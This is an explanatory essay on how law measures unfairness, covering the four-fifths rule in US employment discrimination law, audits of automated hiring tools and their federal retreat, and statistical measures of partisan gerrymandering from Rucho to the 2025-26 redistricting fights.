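Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before the Act took effect, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, employed Black workers at one of its plants only in the lowest-paid department. The company later required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass general tests to get the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men.

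A trial court found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing their jobs adequately without a diploma. The Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, meaning that a rule applied to everyone falls more heavily on one group.

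A disparate impact is not illegal in itself. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, describes three steps in a modern case:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
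3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII does not specify how large a gap has to be at the first step. The agencies needed a figure, if only to decide which employers to investigate.

### The ratio and its mistakes

Four agencies adopted one in 1978, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission. Under the Guidelines, they would generally treat a group's results as evidence of disparate impact if

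selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group < 0.8

The four-fifths figure was a fairly casual compromise that predated the Guidelines. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, a California advisory committee chose it in the early 1970s because some members wanted 70 per cent and others wanted 90.

Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 0.5 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. If it had filled the same 60 jobs with 42 white applicants and 18 Black applicants, the rates would have been 52.5 and 45 per cent, and it would have passed with a ratio of about 0.86.

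The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so it can mislead when the numbers are very small or very large. To see how easily chance could have produced a gap, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance alone:

(r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. Courts often regard a result above two or three as hard to explain by chance.

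| Group A hired | Group B hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.5 | Fails | 3.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails | 0.9 |
| 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,250 of 5,000 | 0.9 | Passes | 5.0 |

The employer with 20 applicants fails the rule but has probably done nothing worth investigating. If it had picked the eight hires at random, one group would have got at least two more jobs than the other about 65 per cent of the time. If one job had gone to someone from the other group instead, there would have been no gap.

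The employer with 10,000 applicants passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Something in its hiring process almost certainly favours group A, and group B has 250 fewer jobs than it would have had at group A's rate. Someone could still accept that the gap is real and think five percentage points is too small to justify an investigation.

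The Guidelines let agencies disregard a ratio below 0.8 that rests on small numbers of people, and act on a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

They also don't account for how the result depends on whether people count successes or failures. If 98 per cent of white applicants and 90 per cent of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, but Black applicants fail five times as often as white applicants.

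### What happens after an employer fails

The agencies described the ratio as a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. An employer that failed the four-fifths rule could still defend its test by *validating* it, which means producing evidence that it relates to the job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence: that scores predict performance, that the test covers important parts of the work, and that it measures a characteristic people need to do the work well.

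The electricians' college admitted 60 per cent of northerners and 30 per cent of southerners, so its ratio is also 0.5. Title VII covers training programmes but not discrimination between districts, so suppose the two groups were of different races. The college would have a good defence, because 36 of the 45 people it admitted would finish the course, compared with 14 of the 55 it rejected. The councillor could then propose an alternative, such as extra questions for applicants near the cutoff. If these cost little and reduced the gap, the college would have to explain why it wouldn't use them.

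This arrangement combines several ideas of fairness without ranking them. The ratio at the first step loosely requires equal selection rates, the employer's defence depends on accurate prediction, and the last step gives some weight to capable people whom a better test would have admitted. In Cole's Case B from the 1970s, three of the four selection rules would have fallen below the four-fifths ratio, including the equal opportunity rule, at about 0.78. A college using any of those three would have had to justify its test, but it could have kept its definition of fairness.

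The ratio would be a poor measure of fairness because it doesn't account for who could do the job or why the employer turned people away. It works much better for the narrower purpose of identifying differences in selection rates large enough to be worth explaining, and an agency can use it for that without a theory of what employers owe applicants.

### Why opponents could accept it

People could support disparate-impact law on either of two views of discrimination. In the first view, discrimination is a matter of intent, but employers rarely admit to it, so courts have to look for indirect evidence. If a requirement excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and has no use on the job, someone may have chosen it to keep Black applicants out. In the second view, the law should oppose *group subordination*, the process by which a group that has been kept down stays down. A diploma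 requirement can carry the effects of segregated schools into the workplace even if the employer means well.

*Griggs* can be read to support both views. The Office of Legal Counsel, which favours the first, points out that Duke Power had segregated jobs and facilities, and that it introduced its new written test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. A supporter of the second view can point to the Court's statement that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The Court also refers to a fable in which someone offers milk to a fox and a stork in a vessel that only one of them can drink from. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the point is that the host knew this. Someone worried about subordination could say that the stork goes thirsty whether or not the host knew.

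Both can therefore support a rule for investigating employers with low ratios. This is close to what Sunstein means by an incompletely theorised agreement. His example is the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines. He quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who said its members relied on past practice because there were good arguments on opposing sides and they couldn't work out how much punishment each crime deserved.

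Sunstein thinks such agreements are respectful because people can settle a case without attacking one another's deepest commitments. An investigator can ask for an employer's hiring records without first telling the employer that its view of equality is wrong. Sunstein also thinks these agreements make a society more stable. One reason may be that a rule with several independent justifications can remain in place even if any one of them is rejected. Reagan administration officials disliked the Guidelines and considered revising them in the 1980s, but left them in place.

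Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend these agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. American hiring in 1978 met both conditions. Agencies had complaints to deal with, and the testing profession had just spent a decade failing to agree on a definition of fair selection.

Most employers used the ratio because agencies used it, and an employer can obey a rule for fear of an investigation without agreeing with it. The long life of the Guidelines shows that people with opposed theories of fairness could use the same measure, but it is weaker evidence that they all thought the measure was a good one.

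### The case for good-enough rules

Critics of a rule like this can always find a kind of fairness that it neglects. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, think such criticism is a bad way to regulate. They imagine a court choosing between three risk scores. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second errs equally often across groups, but more often overall. The third matches the first's accuracy and has equal error rates like the second, but it uses more private data. They say that governments promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias in their AI frameworks without explaining which to give up when these conflict, so a regulator can criticise whichever score the court picks.

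Bambauer and Zarsky cite an example of such criticism from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which described a lender whose software charged a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University, and presented it as discrimination. They object that the two universities' graduates also differ in average earnings, and that nobody had said in advance which disparities a lender must avoid.

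They accept that some systems are needlessly unfair. One example is the health-care algorithm that used cost to measure need, which its designers could probably have fixed without making it less fair in other ways. They think that once a designer has made all such improvements, it should be enough to choose deliberately between the remaining kinds of fairness. If the law sets no clear priority, a system that results from well-considered trade-offs should count as "fair enough".

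The four-fifths rule meets their complaint about notice, since an employer can calculate its ratio before an agency does. It also produces more agreement than their own standard, because two people who disagree about fairness will often disagree about whether a trade-off was well considered but will get the same answer when they divide 30 by 60. However, the ratio covers only one disparity, so an employer has to look elsewhere to find out whether its process is unfair in any other way.

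### Two cases the ratio could not settle

Sunstein advises judges to use no more theory than a case requires, but accepts that courts sometimes need abstract principles. Two Supreme Court cases show how hiring disputes can require such principles.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates for promotion and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a state agency's written test, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then chose among those who had passed and promoted 22.9 per cent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white ones. It argued that the Black candidates had no claim because the final results favoured them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that those who had failed the test could sue, because Title VII protects individuals and not only groups. The dissenting justices thought that a claim built on group statistics should be judged by the group's overall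 result. To decide whether the pass rates or the promotion rates mattered, the justices needed a view about whom the law protects.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, and a group of firefighters who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them, again by five to four. It agreed that the pass rates fell well below the four-fifths standard but held that a statistical gap alone did not justify discarding the results because of race. The city would have needed a strong basis for believing that it would lose a disparate-impact case, for instance because the exam was unrelated to the job.

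The majority treated the ratio as a reason to investigate, as the Guidelines intended. But the case also showed that the ratio can change employers' behaviour before anyone investigates. The employer with 120 applicants could pass the four-fifths rule by moving six jobs from white applicants to Black applicants, without improving its test. Someone who wants the law to reduce racial hierarchy might accept this, but someone who thinks discrimination means treating people differently because of race would say the employer had broken the law to satisfy the rule. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate-impact law was consistent with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

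### New York City keeps the ratio and drops the inquiry

New York City reused the calculation for software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that largely make or replace an employer's hiring or promotion decisions. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

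The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio is the same fraction as in the Guidelines. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score for everyone.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48 / 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5 / 15, or 0.33. The employer could legally publish the first figure, even though the second measures who got interviews.

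The city also left out most of what made the ratio useful in federal law. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. The city's law does not require anyone to explain a low ratio, though it might embarrass the employer or help someone who sues under Title VII.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. An employer that gets a low ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't covered.

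The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. Officials there had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

None of this was due to disagreement about what fairness is. The city had a stated measure that anyone could calculate, but lacked clear coverage, active enforcement and a next step, which federal agencies had built around the same fraction in 1978.

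### The federal government withdraws

Federal policy began to change in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, the order objected that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. That description fits the four-fifths rule poorly as the agencies wrote it, since an employer can answer a low ratio by validating its test. The presumption might still feel nearly insurmountable to an employer if validation is slow, expensive and uncertain.

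Agencies can stop enforcing parts of Title VII, even though a president can't repeal it by executive order. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, partly because it considered intentional discrimination worse. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were making more decisions with AI tools that could be biased. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money.

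The most detailed attack came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional, though it did not object to the fraction itself. It argued that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race, as New Haven did. It also thought the Guidelines demanded far too much of an employer defending its test. For example, an employer that relies on showing that scores predict performance has to meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

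The Office of Legal Counsel rejected disparate-impact liability for effects alone, but kept the view, taken from Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, that statistics can help to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. It revised each step of a case to reflect that view. Workers must prove that the specific practice caused the gap. Employers need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Any alternative must work just as well, including on cost, and if that is reasonably debatable, the employer should win.

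On this reading, courts should presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, both of which Duke Power used, are related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel can still explain why the company deserved to lose, since its history of segregation and the timing of its test suggest that it intended to discriminate. But an employer with a clean record could impose the same diploma requirement and exclude the same people with little risk of liability.

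All four agencies that issued the Guidelines, or their successors, have turned against them. OPM, the federal personnel office that replaced the Civil Service Commission, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which took effect on 26 October 2026, abolished the version that applied to federal contractors. The EEOC planned to rescind its version in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

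The government may also stop collecting some of the data. The EEOC (2026) voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their workers by race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the vote was 2–1 and that Commissioner Kotagal defended the figures as useful for disparate-impact analysis. The EEOC has estimated that the main report costs employers about $273 million a year. A separate plan matters more for the four-fifths rule because it would end the requirement to keep the records that employers and agencies can use to calculate selection rates by race and sex.

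Disparate impact remains in the statute. The National Law Review points out that workers and state agencies can still bring cases, and that employers who discard their validation records may regret it. Employers would still have to prove that a test is justified, but rescission would remove the accepted method of doing so. Courts may keep using the old methods because those methods reflect decades of research on testing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers to collect the data.

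### A missing theory or ordinary politics

The timing of the retreat looks political. A government that disliked disparate-impact law had replaced one that enforced it, and nobody had found a new fault in the ratio, whose problems with small and large numbers were already familiar in 1978. Dropping the rule doesn't show that the ratio measured nothing, just as abolishing a speed limit wouldn't show that nobody had ever measured a car's speed.

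But the content of the retreat follows from a theoretical disagreement that the 1978 agreement left open. Suppose an employer adopts a test in good faith, but the test predicts performance only slightly and one group's selection rate is half another's. Someone looking for hidden intent can stop investigating once the employer gives an honest reason for using the test. Someone who opposes group subordination will also ask whether such a small gain in performance justifies excluding so many people. Both agree that the test should be investigated, but they disagree about what the employer must show to end the investigation.

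Congress could have settled this in 1991, but it required business necessity without defining it. Sunstein would recognise this as an agreement on a general standard that leaves much of its meaning to be decided by people who took no part in making it. Those people included the Office of Legal Counsel, which reinterpreted the standard 35 years later. A definition in the statute would have made that harder, even if half of Congress had disliked the definition. This is a point in favour of stating a theory, but the protection would not have been complete, because lawyers who believe that a strict standard pushes employers into racial preferences could have called the definition unconstitutional instead.

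Some common ground remains. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as a way to check that a screening tool measures what the job requires. When OPM dropped the Guidelines, it kept its own requirement that federal hiring tests be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job, and its director said that hiring should depend on the ability to do the work. The two sides would probably agree that Duke Power's tests were bad, but they disagree about who should have to prove it and how strong the proof should be.

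## Partisan gerrymandering: courts asked to measure unfairness

In 1978, federal agencies set a numerical threshold for comparing groups' hiring rates and left judges to argue about what should follow when an employer fell below it. No agency had set a similar threshold for electoral maps when American voters asked courts to strike down those that favoured one party. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges should stay out of these disputes because they had no legal basis for choosing between rival ideas of a fair map. Four justices dissented, arguing that judges did not need to make that choice.

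### Four seats from half the votes

American states elect members of the House of Representatives from single-winner districts, and in many states politicians draw the boundaries. *Partisan gerrymandering* means drawing them to help one party. A mapmaker can *pack* many of the other party's supporters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins, and *crack* the rest by spreading them across many districts, so that the party loses each one.

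Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters, and party A gets 55 votes in four of them and 30 in the other.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 50 | 200 |

The parties have equal support, but A wins four seats and B wins one. The last two columns come from Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015), in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap*. They treat a vote as wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner who already has the 50 votes needed. The *efficiency gap* is the difference between the parties' wasted votes as a share of all votes:

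(200 − 50) / 500 = 30 per cent in A's favour

That equals one and a half of the five seats. Stephanopoulos and McGhee wanted courts to presume that a map was unconstitutional if the gap reached two congressional seats, or 8 per cent for a state's lower house, and the advantage was likely to last. The state could then defend the map by showing that the gap came from legitimate policies or from where people live. They explicitly defined gerrymandering by its effects alone, so a mapmaker's motives were irrelevant.

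A party wastes all its votes except the 50 it needs in each district it wins. So A wastes 250 − (4 × 50) = 50 votes, and B wastes 250 − (1 × 50) = 200. If turnout is the same everywhere, only the totals matter, and the formula becomes

gap = (A's share of seats − 50%) − 2 × (A's share of votes − 50%)

Bernstein and Duchin (2017), in *A formula goes to court*, used this version to show that the gap only compares seats with votes and does not really measure packing and cracking. The comparison also doesn't work in the way most people would expect. If A won 60 per cent of both the votes and the seats, the gap would be 10 − 20 = −10 per cent, so a proportional result would count as unfair to A. A would need 70 per cent of the seats to bring the gap to zero.

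Stephanopoulos and McGhee defended the seat bonus built into their efficiency gap because elections with one winner per district usually give the larger party a bonus. Bernstein and Duchin answered that a pattern in past elections doesn't show how many seats a party ought to get. They seem to be right, and anyone who treats a zero efficiency gap as fair has made a judgment about how many seats a majority deserves.

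The gap can also change sharply when votes shift. If six people in every district switch from A to B, A's votes fall to 49 in four districts and 24 in the other. A loses every seat with 44 per cent of the vote, and the gap becomes −50 + 12 = −38 per cent. The same map now looks like a gerrymander for B. The proposed test therefore required evidence that an advantage would survive plausible swings in the vote.

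In 2016 a federal court struck down Wisconsin's state assembly map, which had produced efficiency gaps of 10 to 13 per cent in favour of Republicans. The court treated the gap as supporting evidence and also required proof of partisan intent. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2018 because the voters who sued had not shown that they lived in packed or cracked districts.

### Why the Supreme Court refused to choose

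A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court considered a Republican map from North Carolina and a Democratic one from Maryland. The mapmakers had been fairly open about their aims. David Lewis, a North Carolina legislator, said the map would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats because he didn't think eleven and two was possible. In Maryland, one Republican district was about 10,000 residents over the required population. Officials moved 360,000 people out and 350,000 in, and a Democrat won the seat.

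The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts could not hear partisan gerrymandering claims. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, described three things fairness might mean: more competitive districts, a share of safe seats for each party that matches its support, or adherence to traditional rules such as keeping towns and communities together and protecting incumbents.

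People who hold these different ideas of fairness would judge the five-district map differently. Someone who wants each party's share of seats to match its share of votes will object that A has four of the five seats with half the votes. Someone who wants competitive districts may be fairly content, since four districts have margins of only ten points. A traditionalist can't judge the map without seeing where the towns are. Roberts called the choice between such ideas "political, not legal", and added that a court has to make that choice before it can ask how much partisanship is too much.

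Roberts objected that the federal Constitution did not state a theory of electoral fairness and that judges had no authority to supply one. This is narrower than the claim that nobody can measure fairness without a shared theory of it. He described both maps as highly partisan "by any measure" and accepted that excessive partisanship leads to results that "reasonably seem unjust". He also said that state courts could enforce state rules against gerrymandering, such as Florida's constitutional ban on drawing districts with the intent to favour a party. Many Floridians presumably disagree about electoral fairness, so he cannot have thought that everyone must share a theory of it.

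The Court had been bolder in the 1960s, when it required districts to have roughly equal populations. Roberts distinguished that rule partly because it is easy to apply "as a matter of math". The efficiency gap is easy to calculate too, so ease of calculation can't be the whole difference. The majority accepted that each person's vote should carry equal weight, which is the principle behind equal populations, but denied that this entitled parties to any particular share of power.

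### Thousands of maps for comparison

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that judges should not impose their own vision of electoral fairness. She thought they could avoid it by asking what a state's map would have looked like if its politicians had not been seeking partisan gain. The method has four steps:

1. A computer draws thousands of maps at random that follow the state's own districting rules, apart from any partisan aim.
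2. Researchers add up real votes from past elections within each simulated district to see how many seats each party would have won.
3. They line up the maps from the most Republican result to the most Democratic.
4. They look at where the state's actual map falls.

Two experts did this for North Carolina. Jowei Chen, a political scientist, produced 3,000 maps using the legislature's own criteria. All would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77 per cent would have elected three or four more. Jonathan Mattingly, a mathematician at Duke University, used more general criteria and produced 24,518 maps. Over 99 per cent would have elected at least one more Democrat, and over 70 per cent would have elected two or three more.

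*Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (Herschlag, Kang and colleagues, 2018) explains the work of Mattingly's team in more detail. The simulated districts had equal populations and compact shapes, split few counties, and included two districts with enough Black voters to affect who won. The team also tested a map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges. In nearly every election they tried, that map produced one of the two most common results in the simulations. As the Democrats' share of the statewide vote rose from 43.7 to 51.6 per cent, they went from winning four seats to six under the judges' map, while under the legislature's map they won three almost regardless of how people voted.

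The team then made small changes to the boundaries, producing about 2,500 variants of each map. The variants of the legislature's map were less gerrymandered than the original, while those of the judges' map were similar to the original. This is good evidence that somebody drew the legislature's lines with great care.

Simulated maps can distinguish between cases with the same efficiency gap. Suppose A wins four seats in the five-district state, with an efficiency gap of 30 per cent. If a computer draws 1,000 maps of the state and only 20 give A four seats, the real map looks suspicious. But if B's supporters nearly all live in one city, perhaps 600 of the 1,000 maps would give A four seats, and the same result would be unremarkable.

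Kagan compared Maryland and Massachusetts, where Republicans get about 35 per cent of the statewide vote. In Massachusetts they are spread so evenly that ordinary maps give them no seats, while in Maryland they are clustered in two areas. On these figures the efficiency gap in Massachusetts is (100 − 50) − 2 × (65 − 50) = 20 per cent. In Maryland, where Democrats won seven of the eight seats, it is 37.5 − 30 = 7.5 per cent. So Massachusetts, where geography explains the result, scores far worse than Maryland, whose governor admitted redrawing a district to flip it. Someone who cares only about effects may accept that, but if gerrymandering is a kind of manipulation, the efficiency gap is a poor measure of it.

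### What the baseline takes for granted

Kagan said the comparison used only the state's "own criteria", not any judge's idea of fairness. That is mostly true, but it leaves out some choices.

The most important choice is what to leave out of the simulation. North Carolina's committee had adopted "Partisan Advantage" as an official criterion, alongside others such as compactness. If Chen had included it, the state's map would have looked quite normal. He excluded it to find out what effect partisanship had. But a court that strikes down a map on this evidence must also believe that partisan advantage is a bad reason for drawing a line, at least when it is the dominant reason. The majority rejected that view as a matter of federal law. Roberts wrote that partisan intent was permissible and did not become unconstitutional by being the main motive.

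The remaining criteria aren't neutral in their effects either. If Democrats are concentrated in cities, compact districts will tend to pack them, and the typical simulated map will favour Republicans. A supporter of proportional representation would call that map unfair and reject it as the standard. Kagan answered that the method isn't meant to find a fair map. She accepted that the districts left after removing the manipulation might be fair or unfair "by any number of measures".

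Roberts objected that the baseline would depend on "criteria offered by the gerrymanderers themselves". A legislature could adopt a rule protecting incumbents who owed their seats to an earlier gerrymander, and every simulated map would then contain some of that gerrymander's bias. Kagan saw the use of the state's criteria as an advantage because it prevented judges from substituting their own. It is an advantage as long as courts can reject criteria that are partisan in disguise, but they would need a reason for rejecting them.

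Researchers also have to decide how likely the computer should be to draw each kind of map. Herschlag and colleagues admit that there is no correct answer, for example on whether very compact maps should appear more often than barely acceptable ones. Their results were stable when they changed these settings, and Chen's similar result from different criteria adds reassurance. As in Regnault's work with thermometers, people can trust a finding more when it holds despite changes that shouldn't matter. Results for a map near the middle of the range would probably be more sensitive to such choices.

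Courts would also have to decide how skewed a map must be before they reject it. Roberts asked whether a map could be 20 per cent away from the middle, or 40, or 60. Kagan replied that a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives went too far by any standard, and that courts often judge whether a harm is substantial without a percentage. Her answer works for the worst cases. But as she noted, mapmakers can also generate thousands of maps and pick the most useful one. If courts rejected only the most extreme 1 per cent, a party could choose a map just inside the limit. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) examines whether a mapmaker could game one such test.

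So the baseline does contain a thin theory, which is that legislators shouldn't use district lines to entrench their own party. People who hold any of Roberts's three ideas of fairness could accept it, so it is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. According to *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026), experts have converged on the method. The testing profession never reached similar agreement on its formulas for fair selection.

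### Recognising unfairness without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered a general defence of this kind of judgment in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thought philosophers had spent too long describing a perfectly just society, and that we can compare actual arrangements without such a description. We can find out which of two mountains is higher by measuring both, and knowing that Everest is the highest of all doesn't help. A theory of perfect justice wouldn't be enough to rank two flawed societies either, since they may fall short of it in different ways.

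Sen also pointed out that people can condemn something for several reasons without agreeing which matters most. In North Carolina, someone who wants proportional results should prefer the retired judges' map to the legislature's, because the parties were nearly equal in votes. Someone who wants elections to respond to voters should prefer it too, because its results changed when the votes did, and neither person needs to describe an ideal map to make that choice.

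One objection is that comparisons need criteria too. We can compare mountains because we agree on what height is and how to measure it. To compare maps, we have to know whether to look at seats, competition or shapes, and these can conflict. Suppose the five-district state redrew its boundaries so that A got 70, 70, 49, 31 and 30 votes. The seats would now split two to three, which is as proportional as five seats allow, but only one district would be close. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether we care more about proportionality or competition.

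Sen accepted that comparisons need principles and that some rankings will remain incomplete, and denied only that we need a full theory first. His argument counts against the strong conclusion but not against a modest version of the weak one, since people who rank two maps still have to say what they are comparing. It also depends on the parties caring about some of the same things. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) describes how, after a court struck down North Carolina's oddly shaped map, the state adopted one with much neater districts and a similar partisan effect. A strict traditionalist might see nothing wrong with the new map.

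Recognising an extreme injustice is also easier than correcting it. A court that strikes down a map usually has to approve another, and thousands of simulated maps might be acceptable. Judges can leave that choice to the legislature, but they still need a way to decide whether the replacement is good enough. North Carolina's courts soon faced this problem.

### North Carolina adopts thresholds and abandons them

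After *Rucho*, voters who objected to partisan maps had to rely on state law. In February 2022, the Supreme Court of North Carolina struck down the legislature's latest maps in *Harper v. Hall* (2022). The state constitution does not explicitly ban partisan gerrymandering, so the court relied on general guarantees such as free elections and equal protection. It required replacement maps to give voters of all parties "substantially equal opportunity to translate votes into seats", as quoted by one of the groups that sued (NCLCV Plaintiffs, 2022).

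The court suggested numbers to go with this definition. It thought a map could be presumed constitutional if its efficiency gap was below 7 per cent, or if its *mean-median difference* was 1 per cent or less. The mean-median difference compares a party's average vote share across districts with its share in the middle district. In the five-district state, A's average is 50 per cent and its share in the middle district is 55 per cent, so the difference is five points. The court declined to make any figure conclusive or to give a complete list of measures.

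Disputes over the numbers began almost immediately. Later that month a trial court approved new maps for both chambers of the state legislature but rejected the congressional map and substituted a temporary one. Some of the plaintiffs complained that the state senate map had passed because of its efficiency gap, even though all four experts thought it failed the broader test of equal opportunity. Bernstein and Duchin had warned in 2017 that the gap might become a working definition of gerrymandering, and the plaintiffs described something similar. In December the Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected the senate map in its second *Harper v. Hall* opinion (2022) and made clear that meeting a threshold was not enough.

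By then the voters had replaced the court's Democratic majority with a Republican one. The new majority agreed to rehear the case in March 2023, and in April *Harper v. Hall* (2023) overturned the earlier rulings by five to two. It held that the state constitution gave judges no manageable standard for partisan gerrymandering, much as Roberts had held for the federal one. Under the temporary map, the state had elected seven Republicans and seven Democrats to the U.S. House in 2022. The legislature then drew a new map, and in 2024 the state elected ten Republicans and four Democrats.

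No one had discovered in those fourteen months that the efficiency gap was wrongly calculated or that the simulations were faulty. The 2022 court had left its ruling open to attack by deriving a fairly specific standard from general phrases, then attaching thresholds that other judges could describe as policy choices. The theoretical argument may therefore have been more than a cover for partisanship, though the timing gives some support to the partisan explanation. A shared theory would have made the ruling harder to reverse. An explicit rule in the constitution might have too, though later events in Florida suggest that this is not certain.

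### The redistricting fights of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In August 2025 Texas did so early, at President Trump's request, to gain five Republican seats. Other states followed, including Missouri, North Carolina and Florida to help Republicans and California to help Democrats.

Because of *Rucho*, measures of partisan fairness had little effect on the federal cases. Opponents of the Texas map argued that it discriminated by race, and a federal court blocked it in November 2025. The Supreme Court let Texas use the map in December and reversed the lower court's judgment the following April. In such cases, a state can help its case by showing that it was pursuing party advantage and not sorting voters by race.

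Utah used the measures most directly. Its voters approved a law against partisan gerrymandering in 2018, and in November 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson rejected the legislature's proposed map partly because it was more Republican than over 99 per cent of maps drawn without political considerations. She also blocked a law in which the legislature had tried to choose the measures itself. That law relied on *partisan bias*, which compares the seats each party would win in a hypothetical tied election. Ten years earlier, Stephanopoulos and McGhee had named Utah as a state where a tie was so unlikely that the test would "yield useless results". Both sides accepted that a measure could be evidence but disagreed about which one to use.

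Florida still has the constitutional ban that Roberts cited, and the state's supreme court used the ban to strike down a map in 2015. In June 2026 the same court allowed a new Republican map for the midterm elections (Associated Press, *Florida court allows use of new US House districts drawn by Republicans*, 2026). A written standard evidently doesn't guarantee that a court will stop a map in time for an election.

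In Missouri, voters decided whether to keep the new map. The state's courts mostly argued about procedure, including whether a petition could force a referendum. The state supreme court ruled that it could, as Roll Call's *Missouri and Maryland high courts hand Democrats a pair of redistricting wins* (2026) reports. The U.S. Supreme Court then kept the map out of the midterms, according to Rice's *In a win for voters, Supreme Court blocks Missouri's gerrymandered map* (2026). In November, 62 per cent of Missouri's voters rejected the map.

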